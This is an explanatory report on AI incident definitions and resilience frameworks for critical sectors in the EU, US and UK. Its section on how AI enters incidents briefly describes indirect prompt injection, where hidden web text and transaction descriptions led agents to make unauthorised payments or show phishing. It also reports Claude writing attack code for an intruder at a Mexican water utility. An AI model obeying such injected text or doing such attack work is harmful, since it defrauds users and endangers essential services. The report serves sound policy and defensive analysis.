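# AI Incident Reporting and Resilience Frameworks in Critical Sectors

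## AI in critical sectors and the events that need reporting

AI incident reporting means telling an outside body, usually a public authority, about an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Legislators in the EU, several US states and elsewhere have begun to require such reports for at least some events. When the AI system helps run an essential service, the reports also inform a resilience framework, the duties and institutions meant to keep the service going through a disruption and restore it afterwards.

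A critical sector is a part of the economy whose failure would endanger life, safety or the working of society. Most national lists include energy, water, health, finance, transport and telecoms, though the lists differ. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), notes that some jurisdictions focus on critical functions and so include financial and electoral systems as well as physical infrastructure.

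### What AI does in these sectors

Much of the AI in critical sectors is older and simpler than a chatbot. In power stations and waterworks, it runs in or near operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance from the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partner agencies, describes small trained models that run inside controllers to balance loads or spot anomalies, and larger models that predict when a machine will need repair.

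Grid operators also forecast demand to decide in advance which plants to run. A poor forecast leaves them short of power or paying for power that nobody uses. The usual cause is drift, in which a model loses accuracy as conditions move away from its training data. Predictive maintenance can miss a fault, which leads to the outage it was meant to prevent, or raise a false alarm. In the agencies' worked example, an operator wants 30 days' warning of a generator failure, and the risk they list is that staff replace sound equipment too early.

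In finance, a fraud-scoring model rates each payment for the likelihood of fraud, and the bank holds back those above a cut-off. Scores that are too high stop honest customers from paying, while scores that are too low let through thefts that the bank may discover only when customers complain. Hospitals and clinics use AI to rank patients by urgency and to summarise their records. A ranking error can delay care for the patient who needed it first, and an error in a summary can show a false diagnosis to every clinician who opens the file.

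The agencies also warn that staff who rely on AI can gradually lose the skill of running equipment by hand, which a plant needs when the AI fails.

### Three ways AI enters an incident

An AI system can be the target of an attack, a component that malfunctions, or the attacker's tool. SecurityWeek's *CISA Rolls Out New Guidelines to Mitigate AI Risks* reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, uses much the same division for critical infrastructure: attacks targeting AI systems, failures in AI design and implementation, and attacks using AI.

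Attackers often manipulate AI systems through the text those systems read. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in its public incident monitor, describes two campaigns in which attackers hid instructions in web pages. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, followed the instructions and made payments their users had not authorised. This technique, called indirect prompt injection, can also be used against a bank without a malicious website. *Securing a European Bank's Financial AI Assistant*, by the security firm Blue41, explains how an attacker could write instructions in the description field of an ordinary transaction. When the customer later asked the bank's assistant about recent payments, the model would receive the description as input, and its answer could show the customer a phishing message inside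 the bank's own app.

AI systems can malfunction without being attacked. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, describes a London patient whose medical record falsely listed diagnoses of diabetes and suspected heart disease. Annie, an AI tool made by Anima Health, had written the summary in his record and invented a hospital address. He received an invitation to diabetic screening because of the false entry.

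The clearest case of AI as the attacker's tool in a critical sector comes from a water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico. *AI in the Breach*, a report by the industrial security firm Dragos, reconstructs how an unknown intruder got into the utility's office network in January 2026, using Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data. Claude wrote a 17,000-line attack script. The intruder had shown no earlier interest in industrial systems, but Claude identified a server that linked the office network to the plant's controls and ran a large automated password-guessing attack against it. The attack failed, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder reached the control systems.

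The distinction matters when drafting rules because a different party is best placed to report each kind of event. The Monterrey utility could be attacked with AI whether or not it used any AI itself. A duty that binds only organisations using AI systems would miss such an attack, while a general cybersecurity duty might capture the intrusion without anyone recording that AI had carried it out. The presence of an attacker also changes what the recipient of a report needs to know. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) treats the presence of an attacker as the fundamental difference between security incidents and other AI incidents. It defines an AI security incident as one that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and leads to harm.

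### Incident, hazard and near miss

There is no single accepted meaning of "AI incident". Two definitions dominate, and they part ways over events in which nobody came to harm.

The wording in the OECD's *Name it to tame it* makes an AI incident an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, directly or indirectly. The harm must be of one of four kinds:

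- injury or other harm to people's health;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. This includes near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not, as Perset and Aranda state explicitly. They also class AI-related risks in general as hazards, which complicates a reporting rule because a risk, unlike a near miss, may have no date or place.

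The AI Incident Database, a public archive of documented cases, uses a different definition. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. For an event to qualify as a near harm, the system must have helped to create a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something independent of the system must have broken the chain. A built-in safeguard that works as designed does not usually count. Harm that has not yet occurred or been detected is classed as an "issue".

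The London patient's case shows that classification depends on the definition used and on small details of the facts. According to Patient Safety Learning, he thought the screening letter was a clerical mistake until a nurse at a routine blood test the next day questioned the diagnosis and went through his record with him. If he suffered no harm, the case is a hazard under the OECD definition. Under the database's definition it can be an incident, because the nurse, who was outside the system, interrupted events that might have led to treatment for a disease he did not have.

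| Version of the case | OECD | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| The patient takes medicine he does not need and falls ill | Incident | Incident |
| A nurse questions the entry before any treatment | Hazard (near miss) | Incident (near harm) |
| The software detects and deletes its own false entry | Hazard, if harm was plausible | Usually not near harm |
| A researcher shows in a test that the tool can invent diagnoses | Hazard | Issue |

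Even the nurse's version could arguably count as an incident rather than a hazard. The OECD counts psychological harm as harm to health, so real distress would make it an incident. A lawyer might also argue that a false medical record already breaches the patient's data protection rights.

Labelling also varies in practice. The OECD's monitor draws on news coverage, and AI generates the explanations for its labels. Its entry on Monterrey, *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (OECD, 2026), classes the event as an incident because the intruder stole data. The failed attempt on the control systems, which a water regulator would probably most want to hear about, did not affect the label. Another entry, *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (OECD, 2026), counts weaknesses that a security firm found in two companies' agent platforms as realised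 harm. Atherton and McGregor would exclude a security demonstration by default, unless someone had exploited the weakness and done damage, or nearly had.

In a comparison updated to July 2026, Bieringer and colleagues report more than 16,600 entries in the OECD monitor and more than 1,500 in the AI Incident Database, but neither figure measures how often AI goes wrong.

The choice of definition has its largest practical effect on near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes them in its working definition of an incident. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) find that most policy definitions, including the EU AI Act's, start from realised harm. They also note that high-risk industries with mature safety practices collect near misses systematically, but AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

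Some events are hard to classify under any of the definitions. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, November 2026) describes IT teams rushing to patch security flaws that AI had found, with some of the patches causing outages. Nobody had attacked an AI system or used one as a weapon, and the AI had done its job correctly. The word "indirectly" in the OECD's definition could still cover these outages, and so could the database's causal test, which depends on whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. But Atherton and McGregor also tell editors to leave out stories in which AI is merely adjacent, and that seems the better reading here because the fault lay in the patching. A rule that counted such outages as AI incidents would overwhelm the people receiving reports with ordinary IT failures.

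### Who sees what along the supply chain

Several organizations are usually involved in bringing an AI product to the public. A model developer trains a general-purpose model. A provider builds a product on that model, or trains a model of its own, and places the product on the market under its own name. An operator, which the AI Act calls a "deployer", uses the product in an essential service that it runs. Patients, account holders and households depend on that service.

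Real chains are more complicated. The agencies' guidance on operational technology also mentions equipment suppliers, system integrators and managed service providers. An operator may also build its own system, which makes it the provider too. The US Department of Homeland Security's framework, which HSDL's *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* summarises, adds companies that supply cloud and computing capacity.

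Each party to an incident sees only part of it. In the London case, the patient had a letter that made no sense to him. The nurse could spot the contradiction between the record and the patient, but could not tell from the record why the tool had made the error. A clinic can search its own files for similar errors, but not those of other clinics. The provider could compare outputs across all its customers once someone told it that this output was false. If such a product runs on another company's model, that company may see the input text and a fluent summary, with no sign that a healthy man is about to attend a diabetes screening.

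Sidhu and colleagues write that, in general, no single actor sees all the signals of an incident, because they are scattered among partner companies, cloud providers, downstream developers and the applications that use a model's output. Automated monitoring helps only partly. They cite a 2025 study of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues, in which people rather than monitoring software reported 38.3% of incidents.

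When an attacker uses AI as a tool, some of the evidence lies outside the victim's organization. The utility in Monterrey could in principle see failed logins, and the model developers could see requests for code, but neither had the other's information. Outsiders had to connect the two. Researchers at the firm Gambit Security recovered the intruder's materials in late February and later brought in Dragos.

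Shared products make the problem worse. Bieringer and colleagues explain that a vulnerability can cause many incidents and an incident can exploit several vulnerabilities. They therefore want reports to record where in the supply chain a weakness began, so that others who depend on the same component can be warned. If two banks buy the same assistant and it behaves strangely at both, each bank may reasonably blame bad luck, but someone who receives both reports might find the common cause.

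### Why voluntary disclosure falls short

A body that collects incident reports will receive few of them if reporting is optional. Disclosing an incident takes staff time, brings bad publicity, and can lead to lawsuits or an investigation. Most of the benefit goes to other operators, including competitors, who can fix the same fault, to researchers who learn of a new risk, to insurers who can price it, and to the public. Each organisation, considering only its own interests, will therefore disclose less than would be good for the sector, even if all of them would be better off if everyone disclosed fully.

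Experience in other fields fits this reasoning. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed reporting in healthcare, transport and cybersecurity in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. It found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare, and that the US government had moved from voluntary cybersecurity standards towards mandates in selected areas. For AI, most of the public databases that Bieringer and colleagues surveyed rely on media coverage rather than reports from the organisations involved. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that AI incidents are so under-reported that even a database that overcounts some of them probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm.

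Late warnings are also a problem. The Monterrey intrusion began in January 2026, but WaterISAC, the US water sector's information-sharing centre, did not circulate its notice, *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), until 7 May, the day after Dragos published its findings. American utilities thus learned of the method about four months late, through a security company's publication. A reporting duty might not have prevented the delay, because it would have had to bind a Mexican utility and carry the warning across a border, and nobody can report an intrusion they have not noticed. Mandates also cost money to comply with and administer, and Sidhu and colleagues expect the burden on reporters and authorities to grow with the range of events covered. CSET therefore proposes mandatory reporting for specified incidents, with voluntary reports and reports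 from the public to cover others.

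## How sectoral resilience frameworks are structured

Legislators usually put a reporting duty inside a larger law about keeping an essential service running, and how much a report achieves depends on the rest of that law.

The first step in designing a framework is deciding which operators must comply with it. A government can name them individually or set a rule, such as a minimum number of staff, that covers every operator that meets it. Naming operators lets officials choose the most important ones, but it takes years. A size rule applies immediately, but it leaves out a small waterworks that is a town's only water supply.

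The operators then assess their risks and choose protective measures to match, such as backups, access controls and a way to do the work by hand. Mistakes at this stage can weaken their response to later failures. For example, a water company that leaves its demand-forecasting model out of the assessment will have no plan for when the model fails, and its engineers may spend hours looking for a fault in the pumps.

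Operators report incidents that occur despite those measures. A report can go to a computer security incident response team (CSIRT), which helps the victim and warns others who run the same equipment. It can also go to the sector authority, the public body that supervises the sector, which can inspect the operator, order changes and impose fines. Over several years, reports should also correct the risk assessments, which otherwise rely on guesses about how often things fail. The authority also needs the list of operators to know who should be reporting. Without it, the authority cannot tell whether a lack of reports means there were few incidents or that operators did not report them.

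In return, operators get shared services. These include CSIRTs, information-sharing centres where companies in one sector exchange warnings, and exercises in which companies and officials rehearse a crisis. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said of this arrangement that "one organization's detection is another's protection" (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

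### The EU's three laws

The EU divides its resilience rules among three laws that it adopted together in December 2022. The Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive covers floods, sabotage, pandemics and other threats outside cybersecurity, while NIS2 covers cybersecurity. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets separate rules for finance.

| | CER Directive | NIS2 | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
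| Threats | All natural and human threats except those NIS2 covers | Anything that endangers computer systems and networks, including physical damage to them | Attacks on and failures of the digital systems that financial firms use |
| Whom it binds | Operators that a national government names, in 11 sectors | Most medium and large organisations in 18 sectors, and some small ones | 20 kinds of financial firm |
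| Who supervises | National authorities | National authorities | National financial supervisors, with EU authorities overseeing critical technology suppliers |

Under the CER Directive, each government assesses the risks to its essential services and then names the critical operators. In choosing them, it must consider how many people use a service, which other sectors depend on it and whether users have an alternative. The deadline for naming operators was 17 July 2026, so the rules are only now starting to apply to them. An operator notified in August 2026 has nine months to assess its own risks, and must protect its service and report incidents from June 2027.

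Whether NIS2 covers an organisation in a listed sector depends mainly on its size. The directive generally applies to organisations with at least 50 staff or an annual turnover and balance sheet above €10 million. It also covers every operator identified as critical under the CER Directive, whatever its size, which can include a small waterworks. Article 21 lists ten kinds of protective measure, including incident handling, backups, staff training and supply chain security. The board must approve the measures and can be liable if the organisation neglects them. For the most important organisations, the maximum fine under national law must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

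When an operator sends an early warning under NIS2, the CSIRT or authority must reply, within 24 hours if possible, with initial feedback and, if the operator asks, advice on what to do. Under the directive, notifying must not in itself increase the operator's liability, but the authority that receives the report may also be the one that inspects and fines the operator.

EU directives take effect through national law. Member states had until October 2024 to pass laws implementing the CER Directive and NIS2, but most missed the deadline, and the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 over NIS2 alone.

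DORA is a regulation, so it has applied directly since January 2025 without national laws. Financial firms follow its rules on risk management and reporting instead of those in NIS2. They must also test their systems. Supervisors select some firms for a more demanding test, required at least every three years, in which testers imitate a real attacker on live systems.

DORA goes further than the other two laws in regulating suppliers. Each financial firm keeps a register of its contracts with technology suppliers and gives it to its supervisor. The three EU financial authorities combine the registers to identify suppliers the sector could not easily replace, and designate those as critical. One of the authorities then oversees each critical supplier directly and can demand documents, inspect premises and issue recommendations. A supplier that refuses to provide information or admit inspectors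 faces daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover. If a supplier ignores the recommendations, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend their use of its service.

### Sixteen American sectors

The US has no single law of this kind. Federal policy divides critical infrastructure into sixteen sectors and gives each a lead agency, such as the Department of Energy for energy and the Environmental Protection Agency for water. CISA coordinates across all sectors. A lead agency's power to impose requirements depends on the laws Congress has passed for its sector.

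The electricity sector has binding security standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, an industry body, writes them, and a federal commission approves and enforces them, with fines that can exceed $1 million per violation per day. The standards cover the high-voltage grid but mostly exclude local distribution lines.

The water sector relies much more on voluntary practice. Federal law requires systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and write emergency plans, but sets no cybersecurity standard for them. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to have state inspectors check cybersecurity during their regular surveys. Several states and two water associations challenged the plan in court, and the agency withdrew it within months. As a result, a forecasting tool that can come under enforceable security standards in a grid control room may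 be covered by little more than advice at a water utility.

Voluntary practice depends on trust between companies and officials. From 2006, they met through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), according to Hogan Lovells' *CISA reevaluating its critical infrastructure public-private partnership*. FDD, a Washington research institute, explains in a 2026 policy brief that companies valued CIPAC because its meetings were exempt from a law that opens government advisory committees to the public, which let them speak frankly about their weaknesses. The Secretary of Homeland Security abolished the council in March 2025. Industry representatives told reporters that their sectors had then stopped discussing some sensitive matters with the government, according to Smart Cities Dive.

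The replacement, ANCHOR-CI, came fifteen months later. WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026) gives its full name as the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure. CISA runs it and appoints its members. CyberScoop lists four types of council: those for individual sectors, cross-sector threats, industry and regions. Key meetings will again be closed to the public, though on a different legal basis.

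Smart Cities Dive notes that ANCHOR-CI lacks CIPAC's liability protection, which had given companies the confidence to share information. That could matter for AI, because a utility often has little more than a suspicion at first that a vendor's model is malfunctioning, and its lawyers may advise against sharing that suspicion if doing so could lead to a lawsuit.

CISA was still setting up the structure in September. Geller (2026) reports in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* that at the time the agency was also preparing to hire about 250 people to rebuild its core teams and finishing the rule under which it will receive far more reports.

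### CIRCIA

A pending rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would implement the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, and give the US its first reporting requirement that spans all sixteen critical infrastructure sectors. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces the law to two attacks: a breach of government agencies and companies through SolarWinds software, and a ransomware attack that led Colonial Pipeline to shut down its fuel line to the East Coast. Until then, the government had relied on victims to come forward.

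Congress required organisations to report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours, but left CISA to decide who must report and what counts as serious. CISA's April 2024 proposal, described in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026), would require an organisation in any of the sixteen sectors to report if it was too large to count as a small business or met a criterion specific to its sector. CISA estimated that this would cover about 316,000 organisations. An incident would count even if the affected systems were unrelated to the critical service.

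Industry found this too broad. At public meetings in June 2026, many speakers asked CISA to drop the size test and rely on the sector criteria alone. Others warned that the definition of an incident would bring the agency too many reports of little value. CISA made no commitments, but it repeatedly asked speakers for exact wording, which Fein and colleagues read as a sign that it was considering technical changes.

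The proposal also fit poorly with older rules. *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a blog post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, points out that a utility can be required to report one incident to several federal agencies. CIRCIA excuses an organisation from reporting to CISA if it has already sent another agency a substantially similar report that CISA can obtain, but CISA's proposal named no existing rule that would qualify. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into making the final version fit with existing rules.

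Nobody outside government can yet check what CISA's final rule on cyber incident reporting contains. CISA missed its statutory deadline of October 2025 and sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The law firm Wiley, in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, noted that the text was not public and that it was unclear how far CISA had changed it. Mascellino found the rule still pending on 10 November, and no news of its publication had appeared by early December. Such reviews can take up to 90 days, which would end on 30 December. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. Reporting to CISA is voluntary for power companies and hospitals, though their own regulators may require reports.

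CIRCIA also differs from NIS2 in how it connects incident reporting to supervision. According to Fein and colleagues, its protections include a ban on regulatory enforcement based on a report's contents. CIRCIA reports are therefore meant mainly to warn others and detect attack campaigns, and supervisors must get their evidence for enforcement from other sources.

### Impact tolerances in British finance

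British financial regulators assume that every safeguard will eventually fail. Since March 2022, banks, insurers and other large firms have had to identify their important business services, meaning those whose interruption could cause intolerable harm to customers or threaten the financial system. For each service, the firm sets an impact tolerance, which is the longest the service could be disrupted before the harm becomes intolerable. The firm then maps the people, technology and suppliers behind the service and tests whether it could stay within the tolerance in "severe but plausible" scenarios. Firms had until March 2025 to show that they could stay within their tolerances.

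In a hypothetical example, a home insurer receives 1,000 urgent claims each working day from people who have had to leave their homes and need money for somewhere to stay. An AI model from an outside supplier reads the documents and drafts a decision, which staff approve. Without the model, staff can read the files themselves and decide 600 claims a day, oldest first. The insurer sets its tolerance at one working day's delay, so every claim must be decided by the end of the working day after it arrives.

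The model goes down on the morning of day 1.

| Day | New claims | Decided by hand | Undecided at close | Of these, past the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 600 | 800 | 0 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,200 | 200 |

On day 2 the staff clear the 400 old claims and 200 new ones. On day 3 they clear only 600 of the 800 claims left from day 2, so 200 families wait too long. The insurer can therefore withstand a two-day model outage, provided the restored system can clear the backlog of 800 on the third day. The tolerance applies to the service, not the model, and the manual fallback allows the extra day.

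In general, if *D* claims arrive each day and staff can decide *c* of them by hand, an outage of *k* days stays within this tolerance when

(*k* − 1) × (*D* − *c*) ≤ *c*.

The left side is the backlog at the start of the last day of the outage, and the right side is the number of claims staff can clear that day. To get through five days without its supplier, the insurer needs 4 × (1,000 − *c*) ≤ *c*, so its staff must be able to decide at least 800 claims a day by hand. It could train more people, contract with a second supplier, or pay every urgent claimant a fixed sum at once and examine the files later.

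The result depends heavily on the manual rate, which firms can easily overestimate. If staff have lost practice and manage only 450 claims a day, 550 remain at the end of day 1 and 100 of those are late by the end of day 2, so the insurer can tolerate an outage of only one day. The insurer would probably miss this in a test on paper but would find it by switching the model off for a morning.

The method works better for outages than for wrong decisions. Suppose the model keeps running but wrongly rejects one claim in ten, and the staff approve its drafts without noticing. Every claimant gets a decision within the insurer's time limit, but if someone spots the error after three days, the insurer has already refused 300 families who were entitled to help. The regulators allow firms to add other measures, such as the number of customers harmed, and a service that depends on AI needs such a measure.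 It also needs a way to detect bad decisions, for example by having staff decide a random sample of claims without seeing the model's draft.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Outside finance, the UK still relies on 2018 regulations that implemented the EU's first cybersecurity directive, the predecessor of NIS2. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend them to data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and "critical suppliers" that regulators designate individually, according to Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations*, by the aerospace and defence trade body ADS, estimates that the bill would newly cover around 1,000 service providers. The UK would keep its twelve sector regulators, and each could designate critical suppliers.

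Under the Bill, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority, would also receive each notification alongside the regulator (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026). Data centres and digital and managed service providers would also have to warn customers who were likely to have suffered from the incident. A hospital whose AI tool runs in someone else's data centre could first learn from that warning why the tool has stopped.

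The Bill was not yet law on 5 December 2026. The government introduced it in November 2025, and it went to the House of Lords in June 2026. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December. MLex's *UK implementation plans for cyber bill include phased new duties* (2026) reports that the government will consult on technical thresholds and phase in operators' duties after the Bill passes. ComplianceHub (2026), a compliance website, expects little practical effect before about 2028.

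### What the frameworks say about AI

Most of these laws treat an AI model like any other software. NIS2 and DORA cover computer systems in general, so an operator already has to assess and secure a model that its service depends on. But ordinary software measures do not always suit a model. If a grid operator's forecasts have drifted because the weather has changed, restoring the model from last month's backup will not correct them. The EU puts duties specific to AI in its AI Act, which has its own incident reports and authorities.

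The most specific advice for critical infrastructure is the guidance on AI in operational technology that CISA and its partner agencies published in December 2025. Its four principles are that operators should understand how AI fails, decide whether a given use in a plant is worth the risk, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight with a safe way for the system to fail. It also advises operators to add AI failures to their existing incident response plans and press vendors to disclose the AI inside their equipment. The agencies warn strongly against letting large language models make safety decisions in a plant. The guidance is not binding in itself, though a regulator or court might well treat it as a description of reasonable care.

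In May 2026 CISA added advice, under an initiative called CI Fortify, urging operators to plan for isolation and recovery so that they could keep running during a cyberattack and rebuild afterwards. The advice is not specific to AI but has large consequences for its use. A plant that cuts its outside connections loses any AI model that runs in a vendor's cloud, while the small models inside controllers would keep running. An operator following both sets of advice would need to know where each model runs and whether the plant can manage without it, perhaps for weeks.

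In Britain, the NCSC has concentrated on AI agents. It advises confining them to a restricted environment, supervising them and limiting what they can access (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*).

Parliament has been trying to add AI to a Bill that began as a general cybersecurity law. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) records a committee debate in February, in which the opposition spokesman Ben Spencer proposed that organisations deciding whether an incident was reportable should consider whether a machine-learning system had failed in a way new to their sector. His wording would have covered some near misses, because it included failures that someone had caught in time. MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to 'hostile states' face UK block* (2026) reports that the list of proposed amendments in August included one requiring regulated AI services to prove that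 they could neither carry out nor support attacks on critical infrastructure. This would be very hard to prove about any general-purpose model.

*UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported in September that the UK government had widened the kinds of data compromise that organisations must consider when deciding whether to report, and that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to dangerous AI systems. On 12 October the AI minister, Narayan, announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). An amendment followed a week later. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it would help the government learn how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent repeats. The details of the amendment would follow in secondary legislation.

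These additions centre on cybersecurity. They probably wouldn't cover an AI tool that invents a diagnosis with no attacker involved. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still counted mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the UK's regulation of AI (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

### When many operators depend on one model

The resilience frameworks were designed around individual operators, each responsible for its own service. This design is less suited to AI because a few model developers supply many operators at once, often through other companies' products. If forty hospitals, fifteen insurers and a dozen water companies use tools built on one developer's model, an update that makes the model worse at reading documents could affect them all. Whether anyone has authority over the common cause depends on the country and the sector.

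DORA comes closest to providing it. Its definition of a technology service is broad enough to include access to a model, and firms' registers must also record important subcontractors, so the EU authorities could in principle see that fifteen insurers rely on the same developer through different vendors. But the authorities designate a company only after firms already depend on it. The first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company whose main business is training models. A bank that uses a model through one of those cloud businesses is partly protected, because the authorities can inspect how the cloud company runs the service. They have no such direct power over a separate developer that trained the model and decides when to change it.

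Hospitals and water companies have less help. NIS2 requires them to manage the security of their supply chains, which mostly means writing conditions into contracts, and a hospital has little bargaining power against a large AI company. The directive applies directly to cloud providers, but it is debatable whether a developer that sells access to its model over the internet counts as one, because the definition is based on sharing computing resources and does not mention models. The CER Directive offers little help because it leaves cybersecurity to NIS2 and lets governments designate only operators in its listed sectors.

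The UK Treasury can designate critical suppliers to the financial sector under a 2023 law, and the new Bill would let regulators do the same in other sectors. The Bill's approach depends on a regulator noticing that its sector relies on a supplier, and on later regulations setting out what designated suppliers must do. The autumn amendments may reach developers more directly. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads a new government clause as allowing ministers to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Smith is a critic of the clause, and the government describes its purpose more narrowly as learning from AI cybersecurity incidents. If the wider reading is right, the power would go well beyond anything in DORA, though enforcing it against a company with no British office could be difficult.

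The US has no general equivalent. Under the size test that CISA proposed, a large model developer would probably have to report under CIRCIA as a member of the information technology sector. If CISA has dropped that test, coverage would depend on the sector criteria, which in the proposal included selling technology to the federal government. A covered developer would have to report cyberattacks on itself, but not a faulty update that involved no intruder. CIRCIA would not give anyone the power to inspect the developer or order it to keep an older version available.

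Shared dependence can also make fallback plans fail. Each of the fifteen insurers might pass its own five-day test by planning to hire temporary claims handlers, but if the model fails for all of them in the same week, they will all call the same agencies. Some might instead plan to switch to a second model without noticing that it runs in the same cloud as the first. A supervisor who examines firms one at a time will find every plan sound. The supervisor would have to compare the plans, or run one exercise for the whole sector, to discover that they cannot all work at once.

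## Choosing the purpose, the reporters and the recipient

Anyone drafting a reporting rule should decide what the reports are for before choosing who files them and who receives them. Four purposes are common, and one event can call for all of them: warning others early, helping the victim, learning across a sector, and holding organisations accountable.

Suppose a waterworks uses an AI model to set its chlorine dose, and an intruder feeds the model false sensor readings so that it adds too little. Other waterworks using the same product need the technical details of the attack within hours, but they don't need the victim's name. Whoever notices the attack first, whether the waterworks, the provider or a security firm, should report it to a CSIRT or information-sharing centre that can alert the others.

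The waterworks itself needs help to remove the intruder and restore safe dosing. It will probably ask sooner if the helpers keep what they see confidential and have no power to fine it.

Learning takes longer and depends on different people. A technician on the night shift may know that staff muted the low-chlorine alarm because it went off falsely every day. Staff at other plants may do the same, but the technician is unlikely to report it if an employer or regulator could punish the people involved. A learning scheme therefore has to accept reports from individuals, remove the names and publish the lessons.

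Reports meant for accountability have to include names. Households that drank the water will want to know whether the company ignored a warning, and a regulator can do little with an anonymous report about an unnamed plant. The company therefore has to report under its own name to an authority that can inspect it. The people harmed also need a way to complain directly, because the company has reasons to leave things out of its report.

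| Purpose | Reporter | Recipient | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Whoever notices first | CSIRT or information-sharing centre | Shares the method quickly, withholds the victim's name |
| Help | The victim | CSIRT or other technical team without power to fine | Stays between the victim and the helpers |
| Learning | Anyone who knows something, including staff and users | A body that does not regulate the sector | Removes names, publishes lessons |
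| Accountability | The responsible organisation and the people harmed | A regulator that can investigate and penalise | Regulator knows the names and may publish its findings |

Learning and accountability are the hardest purposes to combine. Wei and Heim explain in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that a single system could in theory serve both but rarely does, because the prospect of a fine deters the voluntary reports that a learning system needs. They suggest that a government wanting both may have to build two systems. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found that only India's policy documents deliberately omit penalties to encourage reporting. Their sample excludes the US and China.

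Lawmakers often don't decide what incident reports are for. Sidhu and colleagues list the purpose of these reports among the field's open problems, and attribute differences between the reporting forms of the European Commission, the OECD and CSET to a lack of agreement about it.

### Wei and Heim's seven dimensions

Wei and Heim break the design of a reporting system into seven choices, which they call dimensions.

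| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning or accountability |
| Who submits and who receives reports | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard (a flaw in the system), situation (the flaw meets outside conditions), near miss, harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
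| Anonymity | Open, confidential (only trusted parties know the reporter) or anonymous |
| What follows a report | Sharing with trusted parties, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action |

The choice of goal narrows most of the other choices. A drafter who wants accountability will usually need a mandatory duty, a named reporter and a recipient with regulatory powers. The framework has only two goals, while the waterworks needed four. This may be because Wei and Heim exclude security incidents, where early warning and help matter most.

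To see how existing systems make these choices, they reviewed nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They picked industries with well-developed reporting, so the review is better evidence of how such systems work than of whether reporting makes an industry safer. Eight of the nine have official or industry channels as well as independent databases, which are the dominant kind in AI incident reporting.

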